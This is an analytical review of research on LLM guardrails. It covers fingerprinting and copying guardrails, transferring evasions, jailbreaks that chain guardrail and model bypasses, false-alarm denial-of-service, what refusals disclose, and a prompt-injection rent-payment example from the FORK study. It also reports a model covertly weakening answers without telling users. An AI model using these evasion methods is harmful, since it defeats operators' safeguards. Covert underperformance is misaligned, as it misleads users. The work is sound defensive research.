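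Shen and colleagues had each detector label about 5,800 texts, half of them hateful, and trained two small language models, BERT and RoBERTa, to copy its labels. The copies agreed with the originals on 93–96% of the texts held back for testing. The researchers then took 120 hateful texts and had a program reword each one until the copy no longer flagged it, which worked at least 95% of the time. They then checked whether the reworded texts also got past the original detector.

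| Original | Copy built on | Agreement | Reworded texts that also passed the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| TweetHate | BERT | 93.3% | 20.8% |
| OpenAI moderation | BERT | 93.3% | 25.4% |
| OpenAI moderation | RoBERTa | 93.6% | 32.7% |
| Perspective | BERT | 95.0% | 37.8% |
| Perspective | RoBERTa | 95.5% | 47.1% |
| TweetHate | RoBERTa | 95.5% | 49.6% |

Even the best copy predicted the original's mistakes only about half the time. The two agree on most ordinary texts because most of those are easy to classify. But the rewording program stops as soon as the copy changes its verdict, so the texts it produces lie close to the copy's decision boundary, where a small difference between the two classifiers is most likely to make them disagree.

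This also makes small differences in agreement matter more than they seem to. RoBERTa's copy of TweetHate disagreed with the original on 4.5% of texts and BERT's on 6.7%, but more than twice as many of the texts reworded to fool RoBERTa's copy also fooled the original. Six copies are too few to establish a general rule, but an agreement rate such as 95% is a poor guide to how well a copy predicts the original's mistakes.

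In *HateBench in the Era of Safer LLMs*, Becker, Jongen and colleagues (2026) repeated the work with OpenAI's newer moderation classifier and confirmed the overall findings. They think the original results were slightly too high, partly because some of the 120 texts were unusually easy to disguise. When they drew a new random sample from the same dataset, the success rate of direct attacks on the detectors was about six percentage points lower.

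An outsider can make a fairly good copy of a proprietary classifier, at least for hate speech, if they can query it directly. No equivalent figures exist for guardrails behind an assistant. Yao and colleagues didn't measure how often the copy and the guardrail agree on individual prompts, or how often the guardrail makes the same mistakes as the copy.

### A name or a copy

Yang and colleagues' AP-Test and a surrogate guardrail give an outsider different things.

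| | Name from AP-Test | Surrogate guardrail |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates needed | a list, with the weights of each | none |
| Messages to the system | 50 per candidate and test | probably thousands |
| Proprietary guardrails | cannot identify them | can imitate them |
| Result | exact weights of an open guardrail, but not the operator's settings | an approximation that reflects the operator's settings |
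| Likely error | a derivative or an unrelated guardrail that matches | wrong verdicts on borderline texts, or the model's refusals mixed in |

If shop A runs Llama Guard 3 with its default settings, knowing the name is far more useful than training a surrogate, because the outsider can download the same weights and the copy should make the same mistakes. If the shop has raised the blocking threshold, the downloaded guardrail will flag messages that the shop lets through. A surrogate would approximate the shop's actual threshold, but the outsider would have to send enough messages to train it that the operator might notice.

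An outsider could also combine the two methods. Shen and colleagues note that earlier extraction studies mostly gave the copy the original's architecture and similar training data, and that their own task was harder because they had neither. An outsider who has matched a system to the Llama Guard family could start with Llama Guard's weights instead of a general model's, then use the system's decisions to correct for a different threshold or for further training like that of Aegis. This should take fewer queries than starting with a general model, but neither Yao and colleagues nor Shen and colleagues tried it.

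## Whether knowing the guardrail helps an attacker

Yang and colleagues present identification as a step towards an attack. They argue that an attacker who has named an open guardrail can treat it as a white box, with its weights open to inspection, instead of a component that only returns verdicts. The argument has four premises:

1. The guardrail makes errors.
2. Naming an open guardrail gives the attacker an exact copy to study in private.
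3. Errors found on the copy recur in the deployed guardrail.
4. The attacker can also overcome the language model behind the guardrail.

Suppose shop A's input guardrail is Llama Guard 3. A fraudster who learns this could download the same model and look for fraudulent requests that it wrongly passes, without sending the shop any messages. The fraudster would then send one of these requests to the shop, but it would work only if the shop's model also complied.

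A guardrail can err by passing harmful text (a miss) or by blocking harmless text (a false alarm). The fraudster needs misses, but AP-Test works entirely with false alarms, so its results support some of these premises less than they seem to.

### How often guardrails are wrong

For some policies, no guardrail can avoid errors. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026) proves that a guardrail can block every forbidden output and pass every permissible one only if some algorithm can decide, for any output, whether it breaks the policy. Such an algorithm exists for a ban on a list of words but not for a ban on programs that would run forever. The proof assumes that the language model can produce any finite string. It doesn't show how often errors occur, which matters because an attacker needs errors that are common enough to find.

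The most accurate guardrail in Young's test, a version of Qwen3Guard, classified 91.0% of prompts from public benchmarks correctly, but only 33.8% of new ones. An attacker's prompts are more likely to be new than to come from a benchmark.

Guardrails also differ in the errors they make. *TRACE* found that ShieldGemma and Llama Guard 2 raise false alarms much more often than they miss unsafe content, while other guardrails often fail to block it. *SkillHarm* (2026) found a similar trade-off when general models served as action guardrails on 200 agent runs. In one of its two attack settings, GPT-5.6 Terra missed 4% of the successful attacks but blocked 42% of the runs in which no attack had succeeded. Sonnet 5 missed 36% of the successful attacks and blocked 26% of the other runs. An attacker who knows a guardrail's name can look up results like these to see which error to expect, even without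 studying a copy of it.

If a guardrail misses enough attacks, though, an attacker doesn't need to know which guardrail it is. *Less Diverse, Less Safe* (2025) tested prompts that were not aimed at any particular guardrail on Llama Guard 3, Llama Guard 4 and two of OpenAI's moderation classifiers. On average, about 82% of the prompts from the most effective source got through. Identifying the guardrail can't add much to that success rate. It could help more against a guardrail that stops nearly everything, because finding a prompt that gets through would take many attempts on the live system.

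### What a copy adds

In *LLM Safeguard is a Double-Edged Sword* (2024), Zhang, Xiong and Mao measured how much having a guardrail's weights helps an attacker, though only for attacks that cause false alarms. They searched for short texts that make Llama Guard 3 block harmless requests, once using its weights and once using only its verdicts. The texts found with the weights worked more often, by 18 percentage points on average and by 8 to 32 points depending on where they appeared in the request.

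The 18-point gap is a rough guide at best. The search without weights produced texts that were about 60% shorter, which made them less effective, so the gap might be smaller between texts of equal length. But that search also reused some results from the search with weights, and an outsider without a copy wouldn't have those and might do worse. Both searches could query Llama Guard 3 directly, whereas an outsider facing shop A would have to infer its verdicts from the agent's replies.

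An attacker who identifies a guardrail can't always get a copy of it. If the operator built the guardrail by giving a general model a private instruction, knowing the model doesn't give the attacker the instruction.

### Whether the errors carry over

An unchanged guardrail should repeat its copy's errors, but the third premise is less certain when the operator has changed something.

The best evidence on derivatives comes from AP-Test, where both versions of Aegis repeated most of Llama Guard's false alarms on ordinary questions with garbled prefixes. This does not show that derivatives also let through the harmful requests that the original misses. Developers have an obvious reason to correct those misses when they train a derivative, but no such reason to correct the false alarms on garbled questions.

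A stricter derivative, one that flags more text overall, would tend to keep the original's false alarms but catch some of the harmful texts the original misses. To find out whether misses carry over, someone could collect harmful texts that Llama Guard passes and count how many Aegis also passes. The weights of both are public, so this experiment would not be difficult, but Yang and colleagues did not include it.

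Errors can also carry over between guardrails that are not derived from each other. Zhang, Xiong and Mao developed texts on Llama Guard 3 and then tried them on four other models.

| Model | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 (used to develop the texts) | 98.8% |
| Llama Guard 2 | 65.8% |
| Vicuna 1.5 7B, a language model | 54.8% |
| Llama Guard | 27.8% |
| GPT-4o | 0.7% |

They conclude that such texts carry over best between models with similar architectures or training data. Vicuna doesn't fit this well, because it isn't a guardrail but refused about twice as many requests as the first Llama Guard. It was also the easiest model to trigger directly, so how easily a model is triggered in general probably matters as well as its architecture and training data.

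Other false alarms are almost entirely specific to one guardrail. In *The Boy Who Cried Wolf*, Shi, Yin and colleagues (2026) made small changes to harmless photographs so that a particular image guardrail would flag them. The changed photographs triggered the intended guardrail 75.6–85.9% of the time, but three other guardrails only 0.7–3.7% of the time. Shi and colleagues attribute the difference to the guardrails' vision encoders, which turn images into numbers. Ordinary image processing had a much smaller effect than changing the guardrail. Compression reduced the success rate against Llama Guard 3 Vision from 78.4% to 71.2%, and smoothing reduced it to 61.4%. A service that runs the identified guardrail but compresses images first would therefore still be vulnerable.

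Some misses may be more widely shared. *When Refusal Looks Safe* (2026) links one kind of miss to imbalanced training data, and groups nine guardrails from six families by the data they were trained on. WildGuard and two GuardReasoner models were trained on different datasets, both of which have the imbalance. If the imbalance causes the same miss in these models, an attacker could find it on one and exploit it on another with unrelated weights.

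Errors that recur in many guardrails complicate the argument that identifying a guardrail helps an attacker, because an attacker can exploit them without knowing which guardrail is present. Knowing the guardrail helps most when its errors are specific to it, but those errors may also be the most likely to disappear when the operator retrains it.

### Getting past the model as well

Davies, Giglemiani and colleagues (2026) note in *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* that human attackers have routinely got past models' safety training but struggle with dedicated classifiers. However, the attacker needs a single message that gets past both, and being able to get past each one separately doesn't guarantee this.

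Let p₁ be the share of an attacker's messages that the guardrail passes, and p₂ the share that would get a harmful answer from the model without a guardrail. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the share that succeeds against both as

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

where ρ is the correlation between the two outcomes. If the guardrail passes 20% of the messages and the model would answer 50%, then 10% succeed when the outcomes are uncorrelated. With a correlation of 0.25 the share is 15%, and with −0.25 it is 5%.

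A negative correlation is plausible, because changing a message to suit the guardrail may make it less effective on the model. The formula also assumes that both defenses receive the same message, so it doesn't apply to success rates measured with one message for the guardrail and another for the model. When Alotaibi and Ahmed estimated the success of an attack on a combined system from separate attacks on its parts, the estimate was too low in every comparison precise enough to judge. Defenders therefore can't assume that a combined system is always harder to attack than the separate results suggest.

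They also tested a guardrail against an informed attacker. They attacked Vicuna, a weakly aligned model, with a method that took account of the defense and checked its messages against the guardrail. The attack success rate was 74% without the guardrail and 3% with it. A different method, with one thirtieth of the search budget, reached 19% against the same guardrail. The 3% rate is therefore partly due to the first method, and another attacker with the same knowledge might do much better.

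How much an attacker gains from a gap in the guardrail also depends on the model behind it. Zhang and colleagues found that when requests arrived in images, which WildGuard cannot read, attacks succeeded 59% of the time with Pixtral 12B but only 4% with Qwen3-VL 8B. A guardrail that reads images reduced the rate with Pixtral to 2%.

### From a name to an attack

Yang and colleagues did not measure attacks after identification. They cite two earlier works to support the claim that attackers do better once they can treat the guardrail as a white box. The first, by Zhang, Xiong and Mao, concerns false alarms. The second, PRP, is a 2024 attack that concerns harmful content but targets systems with an output guardrail. McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues say an input guardrail could easily defeat it.

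In *STACK* (2025), McKenzie and colleagues' attacks succeeded 71% of the time when the attacker could see which layer refused, and 33% of the time when the attacks were carried over from a stand-in system. The two attacks also differed in several other ways, so the 38-point difference can't be attributed to knowing the layer alone.

| | 71% result | 33% result |
|---|---|---|
| Access to the target while developing the attack | could query it and see which layer refused | none |
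| System used to develop the attack | the target itself | a stand-in with a different model and simpler instructions in its guardrails |
| Access to that system's guardrails | verdicts only | full access, including weights |
| Computing time | 507 GPU-hours | 15 GPU-hours |

The attack with the higher success rate used about 34 times as much computing, and its developers could practise on the real target. The other attack also relied on some inside information, because McKenzie and colleagues chose its best version by checking candidates against the target's separate components.

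The experiment did not measure how much an attacker gains from knowing the layer or the guardrail's name. Measuring the value of the layer would have required giving two attackers the same target and the same computing time, and hiding the layer from one of them. A test of the name's value could have compared an exact copy of the target's guardrail with an unrelated stand-in. The 33% success rate does suggest that a stand-in can be useful without being an exact copy, since a standard attack that made no special attempt to defeat the guardrails had a success rate of 0% on the same system.

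*Persona Guardrail*, a paper from engineers at Uber, came closer to varying only what the attacker knows. It had several language models attack the guardrail with one of three levels of knowledge: the general architecture, the exact model and the structure of its prompt, or the full list of requests that the guardrail allows. Knowing the exact model gave no further advantage to attackers who already knew that a guardrail was present. The list helped most, but the guardrail still blocked over 85% of attempts by the most capable attacker when it had the list, and at least 90% in all other cases.

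This is evidence that knowing only a guardrail's name doesn't help an attacker, but it doesn't show whether having a copy would. Uber describes giving the attackers information about the model, but not a working version of the guardrail to practise on. The attackers also refused to produce 17–71% of the first attacks, and an attacker that didn't refuse might make better use of the same information.

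### Fewer queries and fewer flags

An attacker may not need to know which guardrail a system uses. Davies and colleagues got past guardrails at Anthropic and OpenAI when their only feedback was whether each attempt was flagged, but they drew many flags.

The attack took about 660,000 queries against Anthropic's guardrail, which cost $330, and 800,000 against OpenAI's, which cost $210. Those sums would hardly deter an attacker, but the flags might, because Davies and colleagues expect that repeated flags would normally get an account banned. Their own accounts were exempt from bans. The method also took them months to develop.

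Even this attack required some knowledge of the system. An attacker can use a flagged-or-not signal only if they can tell a guardrail block from a refusal by the model. Davies and colleagues already had a way past the models' own refusals, so they could concentrate on the guardrail.

Identifying the guardrail could greatly reduce the number of queries an attacker needs. AP-Test takes 400 messages to test for four candidate guardrails at both the input and the output. The attack that McKenzie and colleagues developed on a stand-in and then transferred needed about 40 more for each harmful request. The total for one request is about 440, or one fifteen-hundredth of the queries that Davies and colleagues sent to Anthropic's system. This comparison is only illustrative, because the systems were very different and AP-Test can't identify either company's proprietary guardrail. Still, most of the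 work would take place on the attacker's own computer, where the operator can't observe it.

AP-Test usually has to be blocked more than 20 times before it finds a match, so an operator who suspends accounts after 20 flags would usually interrupt the test first.

On current evidence, knowing the guardrail probably helps an attacker mainly by saving queries and making detection less likely. This can still decide whether an attack succeeds. If an operator bans an account after 100 flags, an attacker can't use that account for an attack that draws thousands of flags, but might be able to use it for one prepared on a private copy of the guardrail.

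### Turning false alarms against users

An attacker can also use a guardrail's false alarms to deny service to other people. Someone who gets material that triggers the guardrail into legitimate users' requests can cause it to block those requests. Zhang, Xiong and Mao got Llama Guard 3 to block over 97% of requests this way in their most favorable settings.

This attack requires less than the fraudster's because the attacker only wants a block, so the language model's response doesn't matter. The attacker also doesn't need the guardrail to miss anything. AP-Test's evidence is therefore more relevant here, since its probes trigger false alarms, which derivatives appear to inherit. But Yang and colleagues designed each probe around one harmless question and did not test whether the same prefixes would make a guardrail block other people's requests.

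Knowing which guardrail a service uses matters most when the attacker has to prepare the material in advance. Shi and colleagues consider an attacker who puts altered photographs online for unsuspecting users to download and submit to a service. The attacker can't adjust a photograph after a user has downloaded it, and one designed for the wrong guardrail almost never works. Shi and colleagues point out that the attack would suit a dishonest competitor, whose own service could still accept the same images if it used a different guardrail.

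Knowing the guardrail's name matters less if the attacker can try out attacks on the live system. Zhang, Xiong and Mao used only Llama Guard 3's verdicts to make it block 51–87% of harmless requests. The same approach worked on only 12–16% of requests to GPT-4o, where the refusals came from the model's safety alignment.

False alarms can do more than interrupt a service. Shi and colleagues also made the guardrail report a violation of their choice for 77–81% of the photographs. A customer who submits a harmless picture could then appear to have sent sexual or violent content, which is more serious if the operator penalizes accounts automatically. Operators frustrated by false alarms may also loosen or switch off the guardrail, which would help attackers get harmful content through.

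This attack is difficult to defend against without weakening the guardrail. Zhang, Xiong and Mao tried two existing defenses, and both reduced the attack's success. But the guardrails then caught less than 30% of ordinary unsafe content and wrongly flagged more than 10% of safe content.

### What each kind of knowledge could give an attacker

| Knowledge | Possible benefit to an attacker | How well the evidence shows it |
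|---|---|---|
| Presence: there is a guardrail | can plan for a second obstacle besides the model | No separate measurement. |
| Layer: which component refused | wastes less effort on the wrong defense | Weakly. The gap in McKenzie and colleagues' results has several possible causes, though the attack by Davies and colleagues did rely on recognizing blocks. |
| Coverage: what the guardrail checks | can use content that it doesn't check | Well for text guardrails and images, but Zhang and colleagues found that success ranged from 4% to 59% depending on the model. The list of allowed requests helped most in *Persona Guardrail*. |
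| Identity: which product it is | can study an open guardrail in private, or prepare false alarms for it | Well for denying service with images, as Shi and colleagues found. For harmful content it is plausible, but Yang and colleagues did not test it. |
| Decisions: its verdicts on many inputs | can improve an attack from the verdicts, or train a surrogate guardrail | Well for attacks on the live system, at the cost of many flags. *Black-Box Guardrail Reverse-engineering Attack* shows that surrogates can recognize malicious prompts, which is weaker evidence that they share the original's misses. |

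## How much a refusal should reveal

Honest users need much of the same information about a failed request that an attacker does. In *Azure OpenAI returns "I cannot assist" despite content filters*, Mujtaba (2026) asked on Microsoft's support site why an application on Azure kept refusing harmless requests, such as booking a medical appointment. Mujtaba had already set the filters for violence and self-harm to their least strict level. Azure's filter normally returns an error when it blocks a prompt, but these refusals were ordinary sentences, so the model itself may well have been refusing, in which case no filter setting would have helped.

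Anthropic went much further in the other direction when it released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reported that the model deliberately weakened its answers to requests about cutting-edge AI development without telling the user. Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic. After strong objections from researchers and developers, the company agreed the next day to make the safeguard visible. *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported that flagged requests would openly go to an older model, and that requests from developers' programs would return a reason.

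Willison (2026) quotes Anthropic's explanation that people can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be robust, and that takes time. A hidden safeguard can target requests more narrowly, with very few false alarms. The company called this "the wrong tradeoff", but it also told Goldman that users might see more false alarms while it refined the classifiers. Secrecy also put honest users at risk of relying on a weakened answer. An unexplained refusal at least shows them that the request failed.

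### What the APIs disclose

In 2025, McKenzie and colleagues reported that Claude Opus 4's API (the interface for developers' programs) disclosed which component had blocked a request. With GPT-5, an attacker could infer this by comparing successive queries. By late 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both documented more disclosure than McKenzie and colleagues had reported.

Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* lists three formats for refusals. A block by a safety classifier arrives as a successful response with the stop reason "refusal", the model's own refusal arrives as ordinary text, and a request that fails an input check gets a 400 error. A developer can therefore tell a block from a model refusal by checking the stop reason. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* adds that the response to a blocked request usually includes a policy category and a short explanation. The five categories cover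 cyber harm, biological harm, help with competing AI models, attempts to extract the model's reasoning, and other harms.

OpenAI uses separate error codes for some of its safeguards. *Cybersecurity checks* lists `cyber_policy` as the code for requests that OpenAI's cybersecurity safeguards stop. A system that monitors agents for misaligned behavior has its own code, which OpenAI tells developers to look for. These codes identify the layer directly, so nobody needs to infer it from timing or wording.

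Azure discloses the most detail. It can return a severity level (safe, low, medium or high) for each of four kinds of content, even when the developer has turned off blocking. A sample error from Microsoft also includes the name of the operator's custom blocklist that matched the prompt.

| Safeguard | Form of a block | What the developer learns |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's classifiers | normal response marked as a refusal | the layer, and usually the policy category |
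| OpenAI's cybersecurity checks | error with its own code | the layer and the subject |
| OpenAI's monitoring of agents | 403 error with its own code | the layer and the kind of problem |
| Azure's content filter | 400 error | the layer, a severity for each category, and any blocklist that matched |

Severity levels could help an attacker more than the name of the layer that blocked the message. An attacker who rewords a blocked message and sees its severity fall from high to medium knows the change helped, even if the filter still blocks it. A yes-or-no verdict would show no progress until the message got through. OpenAI also lets developers request moderation scores along with a generated answer, but the model still generates normally, so these scores are for the developer's own checks and do not explain a block by OpenAI.

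The online shop can hide all these details behind its stock apology, which protects it from an attacker who is only a customer. An attacker who opens a developer account on the same platform can still read the full responses, though not the shop's own settings or blocklists.

OpenAI's consumer products reveal less, but they still reveal something through timing. *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests* warns ChatGPT users that an extra check can slow a response, and advises them to narrow a permitted request if the content does not appear. In the API, OpenAI may hold back a streamed answer from a user it suspects while it runs further checks, and no text appears if the checks fail. The delay may alert an attacker that OpenAI suspects them.

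The companies partly make up for this openness by penalizing repeated attempts. If an organization repeatedly sends high-risk requests, OpenAI returns errors and emails it a warning, and usually cuts off its access to the model if the requests continue for seven days. Developers can attach an identifier to each customer so that OpenAI can block one person instead of the whole organization.

Anthropic charges for some refusals, even when the classifier blocks the request before the model writes anything. It does this to disrupt large-scale attempts to get around its safeguards, and it charges only in the three categories where it measures few false positives. Blocks for cyber harm are free, so security researchers don't pay for the classifier's mistakes. The charge may not deter a determined attacker, since Davies and colleagues' attack on Anthropic's guardrail cost only $330.

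### The same words after the same delay

McKenzie and colleagues recommend two ways to hide which layer refused, though they present them as advice and not as tested defenses.

One defense is to make every refusal look alike. When a guardrail blocks a message, the system could have the protected model write the refusal, so that no stock sentence reveals the guardrail. This requires one short generation per block. The system would also have to hide every other difference, including status codes and stop reasons. Anthropic's sample response for a block shows zero output tokens, which would reveal the guardrail however natural the wording was.

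Uniform refusals would leave many more developers in Mujtaba's position. The shop's operator would lose little, because they can record the true cause of each refusal in a private log. A developer who builds on someone else's platform has no such log, and the platform cannot share one with every developer without also sharing it with attackers who have developer accounts.

The other recommendation is to run every stage even after a guardrail has flagged the message, so that an early block doesn't produce an early refusal. If the guardrail blocks one message in 100, the model now answers all 100 instead of 99, which adds about 1% to the cost of generating answers. But during an attack the guardrail may block most messages, and the operator pays for an answer to each of them. Honest customers whose messages are blocked also wait longer for the refusal.

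Even then, response time can reveal a guardrail. Suppose the model would take six seconds to write a full answer, while its own refusals take half a second. If the system waits for the full answer, discards it and sends a one-line refusal, the refusal arrives after six seconds. An attacker can conclude that a guardrail blocked the request, but not whether it was the input or the output guardrail. The operator could hide the guardrail's involvement only by delaying the model's own refusals to match. Streaming makes the problem worse, because ordinary answers start to appear almost immediately.

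An agent cannot run every stage just to keep its timing consistent. If the shop's input guardrail has flagged a refund as fraudulent, the system has to stop before the tool call that pays it, and an attacker who watches the account can see that no money arrived.

Neither measure would do much against AP-Test, which counts refusals of harmless probes regardless of how the refusals are worded or how quickly they arrive. They would mainly hinder an attacker who works through the layers one at a time, as McKenzie and colleagues did in their stronger attack.

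### When the agent and the attacker read the same message

In an agent, the refusal also enters the record of messages and tool results the agent works from. The agent may need an explanation to correct its plan, but an attacker who can see the record gets the same explanation. *FORK* (Man, Shang and colleagues, 2026) calls the problem of helping a legitimate task recover after a block without raising an attacker's chance of success "safe disclosure".

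They give the example of a tenant who asks an agent to read the landlord's notices and adjust the rent payment. The rent has gone up by €100, to €1,200. An attacker has added a line to the notice with a new bank account for the rent. The agent proposes to change both the amount and the recipient, and an action guardrail blocks the call.

| Type of message | Content | What the agent does | What the attacker can do |
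|---|---|---|---|
| Silent | The request can't be completed. | abandons the rent change | learns only that the call failed |
| Explanatory | A new recipient must appear in at least two transaction records. | looks for a second record | forges the second record and gets the rent |
| Careful | The last payment was €1,100 to the usual account, and the request covers the amount only. | changes the amount and keeps the recipient | finds no condition to meet with a false claim |

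The explanatory message fails partly because the rule behind it is bad. The guardrail accepts transaction records as proof, and the attacker can write to the text the agent receives as records. If only the tenant's own request could authorize a new recipient, the guardrail could state that rule openly, because a forged record would not authorize anyone.

The shop could apply the same reasoning to refunds. It can say that refunds go only to the card used for the order without giving a fraudster anything to forge, as long as the guardrail looks up that card in the payment system and not in the conversation.

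### Training against an attacker who reads every refusal

FORK's guardrail is a general language model with written instructions. A single model call handles each proposed tool call or reply, first deciding whether to allow it and then, if it is rejected, writing the message. Under the fixed part of the instructions, only the operator and the authenticated user can authorize a new consequential action, and messages must not reveal how the guardrail detects attacks or suggest a step that an attacker could complete merely by asserting something.

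Training adds a library of written lessons, some about decisions and others about messages, and leaves the model's weights unchanged. Man and colleagues wrote 65 pairs of tasks, each with a legitimate goal and a harmful one in the same setting. A second language model plays the attacker, which gets five attempts at each harmful goal and reads every message from the guardrail.

After each round, a program checks what changed in the environment, since an agent's claim of success may be false. If the attack succeeded, the guardrail's library gets a lesson about the decision or message that allowed it. If a legitimate task failed, the lesson may be that the guardrail was too strict. The attacker also keeps a library, and the two sides take turns improving. Each also practises against earlier versions of the other, because a lesson that stops the newest attack could reopen an old weakness.

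Man and colleagues then tested the finished library on FORK-World, a set of 677 scenarios adapted from published benchmarks. In 474 of them, a legitimate user makes a request, and an attacker can alter the user's message and the tool results before the agent reads them. The guardrail receives the original request through a protected route.

In these 474 scenarios, FORK lowered the average attack success rate across three agents from 78.4% without a guardrail to 14.1%. The best competing guardrail lowered it to 55.0%. With FORK, the agents completed 86% of the legitimate tasks while under attack, about the same as without a guardrail. The test is fairly demanding, because an attack counts as successful if any of five attempts works.

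The 14.1% also depends on a strong guardrail model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. With the same library on the smaller Qwen3-32B, the average was 23.9%.

Man and colleagues measured the effect of the messages by comparing several versions of the guardrail on Qwen3-32B, with Qwen3-Next-80B as the agent. The silent version and the version with hand-written disclosure rules had no learned lessons.

| Guardrail | Attack success | Legitimate tasks completed under attack | Legitimate tasks completed with no attacker |
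|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.0% | 73.8% | 81.8% |
| Silent | 30.3% | 58.6% | 70.9% |
| Hand-written disclosure rules | 39.3% | 60.1% | 71.5% |
| FORK | 31.1% | 68.4% | 77.9% |

Compared with silence, the hand-written rules let about 43 more attacks succeed out of 474 scenarios and raised the completion of legitimate tasks under attack by only 1.5 percentage points. FORK let about four more attacks succeed than silence, a difference that could easily be chance, and raised task completion under attack by 9.8 points. The agent still completed more tasks with no guardrail at all.

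The attacker's ability to read the explanations may explain only part of the nine-point rise in attack success. The hand-written rules also raised attack success on AgentDojo, from 1.2% to 2.7%, although that older benchmark uses fixed attacks that cannot adapt to messages. An agent that receives an explanation may keep trying when it would otherwise have given up, which gives the injected instruction another chance to work. The AgentDojo difference is small, though, and may be noise.

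A version of FORK trained against an attacker who couldn't see the messages provides better evidence that it matters whether the attacker reads them. When this version later faced an attacker who could see them, attacks succeeded 39.5% of the time, at least as often as with the hand-written rules. Each of these figures comes from a single training run, so a repeat might give somewhat different numbers.

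### Better decisions or better messages

FORK learns both what to block and what to say after blocking it. Man and colleagues tested the effect of each in another experiment, with Sonnet 4.5 as the guardrail and Qwen3-Next-80B again as the agent. They first added the learned decisions but kept the fixed message, then replaced that message with the learned ones. The recovery rate is the share of attempts with at least one rejection in which the agent still completed the legitimate task.

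| Guardrail | Attack success | Legitimate tasks completed under attack | Recovery rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent, no learned lessons | 22.8% | 64.0% | 38.5% |
| Learned decisions, fixed message | 22.6% | 60.1% | 58.1% |
| Learned decisions and messages | 22.1% | 86.1% | 79.2% |

Without a guardrail, attacks on this agent succeeded 95.0% of the time. A capable model with the fixed instructions provided nearly all the protection before any training, and training hardly changed the attack success rate. With the learned messages, however, the agent completed 26 percentage points more of its legitimate tasks under attack and needed about a quarter fewer tool calls for each one.

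The effect of the learned decisions is harder to interpret. They raised the recovery rate by almost 20 points but lowered the completion rate for legitimate tasks by about 4. Man and colleagues attribute the lower completion rate to the fixed message, which gives the agent nothing to act on, but the silent version used the same message, so that cannot be the whole explanation. The recovery rate is also measured over single attempts with a rejection, whereas a task counts as complete if any of its five attempts succeeded.

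Man and colleagues tested the hand-written disclosure rules only with Qwen3-32B, which leaves out a useful comparison with Sonnet 4.5. Sonnet 4.5 might follow the same rules well enough to write safe explanations without training. An operator with a strong guardrail model could then skip most of the work in FORK.

The attacker in FORK-World was another language model, GLM-5, which adapted during each attempt. Man and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who spent longer preparing against the finished guardrail might find other weaknesses. The results also measure how well agents respond to the messages, and customers or developers who have to act on an explanation themselves may need different wording.

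### What a content classifier can do about unauthorized actions

Llama Guard 3, one of the competing guardrails, made very little difference. With Sonnet 4.5 as the agent, it lowered attack success from 66.3% to 65.1% in the 474 scenarios with a legitimate user. Across the three agents, the average reduction was 3.1 points.

Man and colleagues gave every guardrail the user's original request, so Llama Guard 3 did not fail because it lacked the request. Its makers trained it to recognise harmful content, and an instruction to pay €1,200 into a bank account contains none. The same instruction would be acceptable if the tenant had asked for it. It is harmful because the payment does not match the request, and a list of content categories does not cover that mismatch.

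A content classifier can help more when the request itself is harmful. In three sets of scenarios where the requester was the attacker, Llama Guard 3 lowered attack success against the Sonnet agent by 5 to 15 points. It could also stop an agent from sending an email full of threats. A classifier trained to detect injected instructions, such as Prompt Guard, might catch the attacker's line in the landlord's notice before the agent acts on it. But landlords sometimes change banks, so a well-written line could look legitimate.

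To stop the payment itself, a guardrail has to compare the proposed action with what the user authorized. This doesn't always require a language model. The shop's system could compare the card in a refund call with the card on the order and block the call if they differ. OpenAI advises developers whose agents can take sensitive cybersecurity actions to review each tool call against the approved scope before it runs, and to block the call if the review is unavailable. It describes this review as separate from the safeguards in its API.

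Such a comparison is only as reliable as the guardrail's copy of the request. FORK assumes that the platform keeps this copy where an attacker cannot change it. Without such a copy, the guardrail has to treat every requester as a possible attacker, and Man and colleagues warn that it may reject more legitimate actions. In the 203 FORK-World scenarios where the requester was the attacker, attacks still succeeded 24–35% of the time with Sonnet 4.5 as the guardrail.

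## Whether to keep the guardrail secret

Guard-specific probes work however the system words its refusals, so an operator who wants to keep the guardrail's identity secret has to change the guardrail itself. The operator should first consider whether the secret is worth the effort. Security engineers have argued about this kind of secrecy since 1883, when Auguste Kerckhoffs published six rules for military ciphers. One rule was that a cipher should not need secrecy and should cause no trouble if the enemy obtained it. The modern form of Kerckhoffs's principle is that a system should stay secure when everything about it except the key is public.

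### Looking for the key

A good key is too long to guess, and the messages encrypted with it reveal practically nothing about it. If the key leaks, its owner can replace it in seconds.

Nothing in a guardrail has all these properties. Nobody could guess the weights, but replacing them means training and testing a new model, and every verdict reveals a little about them. The blocking threshold is easy to change, but it is a single number, and changing it also changes how many honest customers the guardrail blocks. A private written policy comes closest, because the online shop could instruct a general model to act as its guardrail and rewrite the instruction whenever it leaked.

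McKenzie and colleagues tested a guardrail of this kind. They gave the general model Gemma 2 an instruction with a few examples, and it stopped more attacks than ShieldGemma, which Google trained from the same base model specifically as a guardrail. (They set each guardrail system to refuse 15% of harmless requests, a rate they admit is impractically high.) But the attack they prepared on a stand-in, with a little inside information, succeeded against the Gemma 2 guardrail 33% of the time. An attacker who has neither the model nor the instruction can apparently get through fairly often, so keeping the instruction secret does not protect the guardrail as a secret key would.

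Kerckhoffs's principle is still useful as a rule for testing. An operator who tests the guardrail against attackers with a copy of it will learn how much of its protection depends on secrecy.

### Delay or false assurance

Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025), in *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"*, accept that secrecy can help. If a company builds the best defenses it can and then doesn't describe them, attackers have to work out the design before they can look for flaws. But they object to relying on secrecy as the main protection, because it gives a false sense of security.

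How long secrecy delays attackers depends on the guardrail. AP-Test needs 50 messages to test for an open candidate at one position, and the first attacker to identify the guardrail can tell all the others. No published method identifies a proprietary guardrail by name, so that secret could last much longer, although an attacker may not need the name.

Park and Park (2026), in *The False Allure of "Security by Obscurity"*, argue that secrecy can make successful attacks more likely. In their game-theoretic model, hackers choose which system to examine. Good hackers report the flaws they find, bad hackers exploit or sell them, and what matters is who finds a flaw first. A hacker's expected gain is

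reward × chance of being first − cost of examining the system

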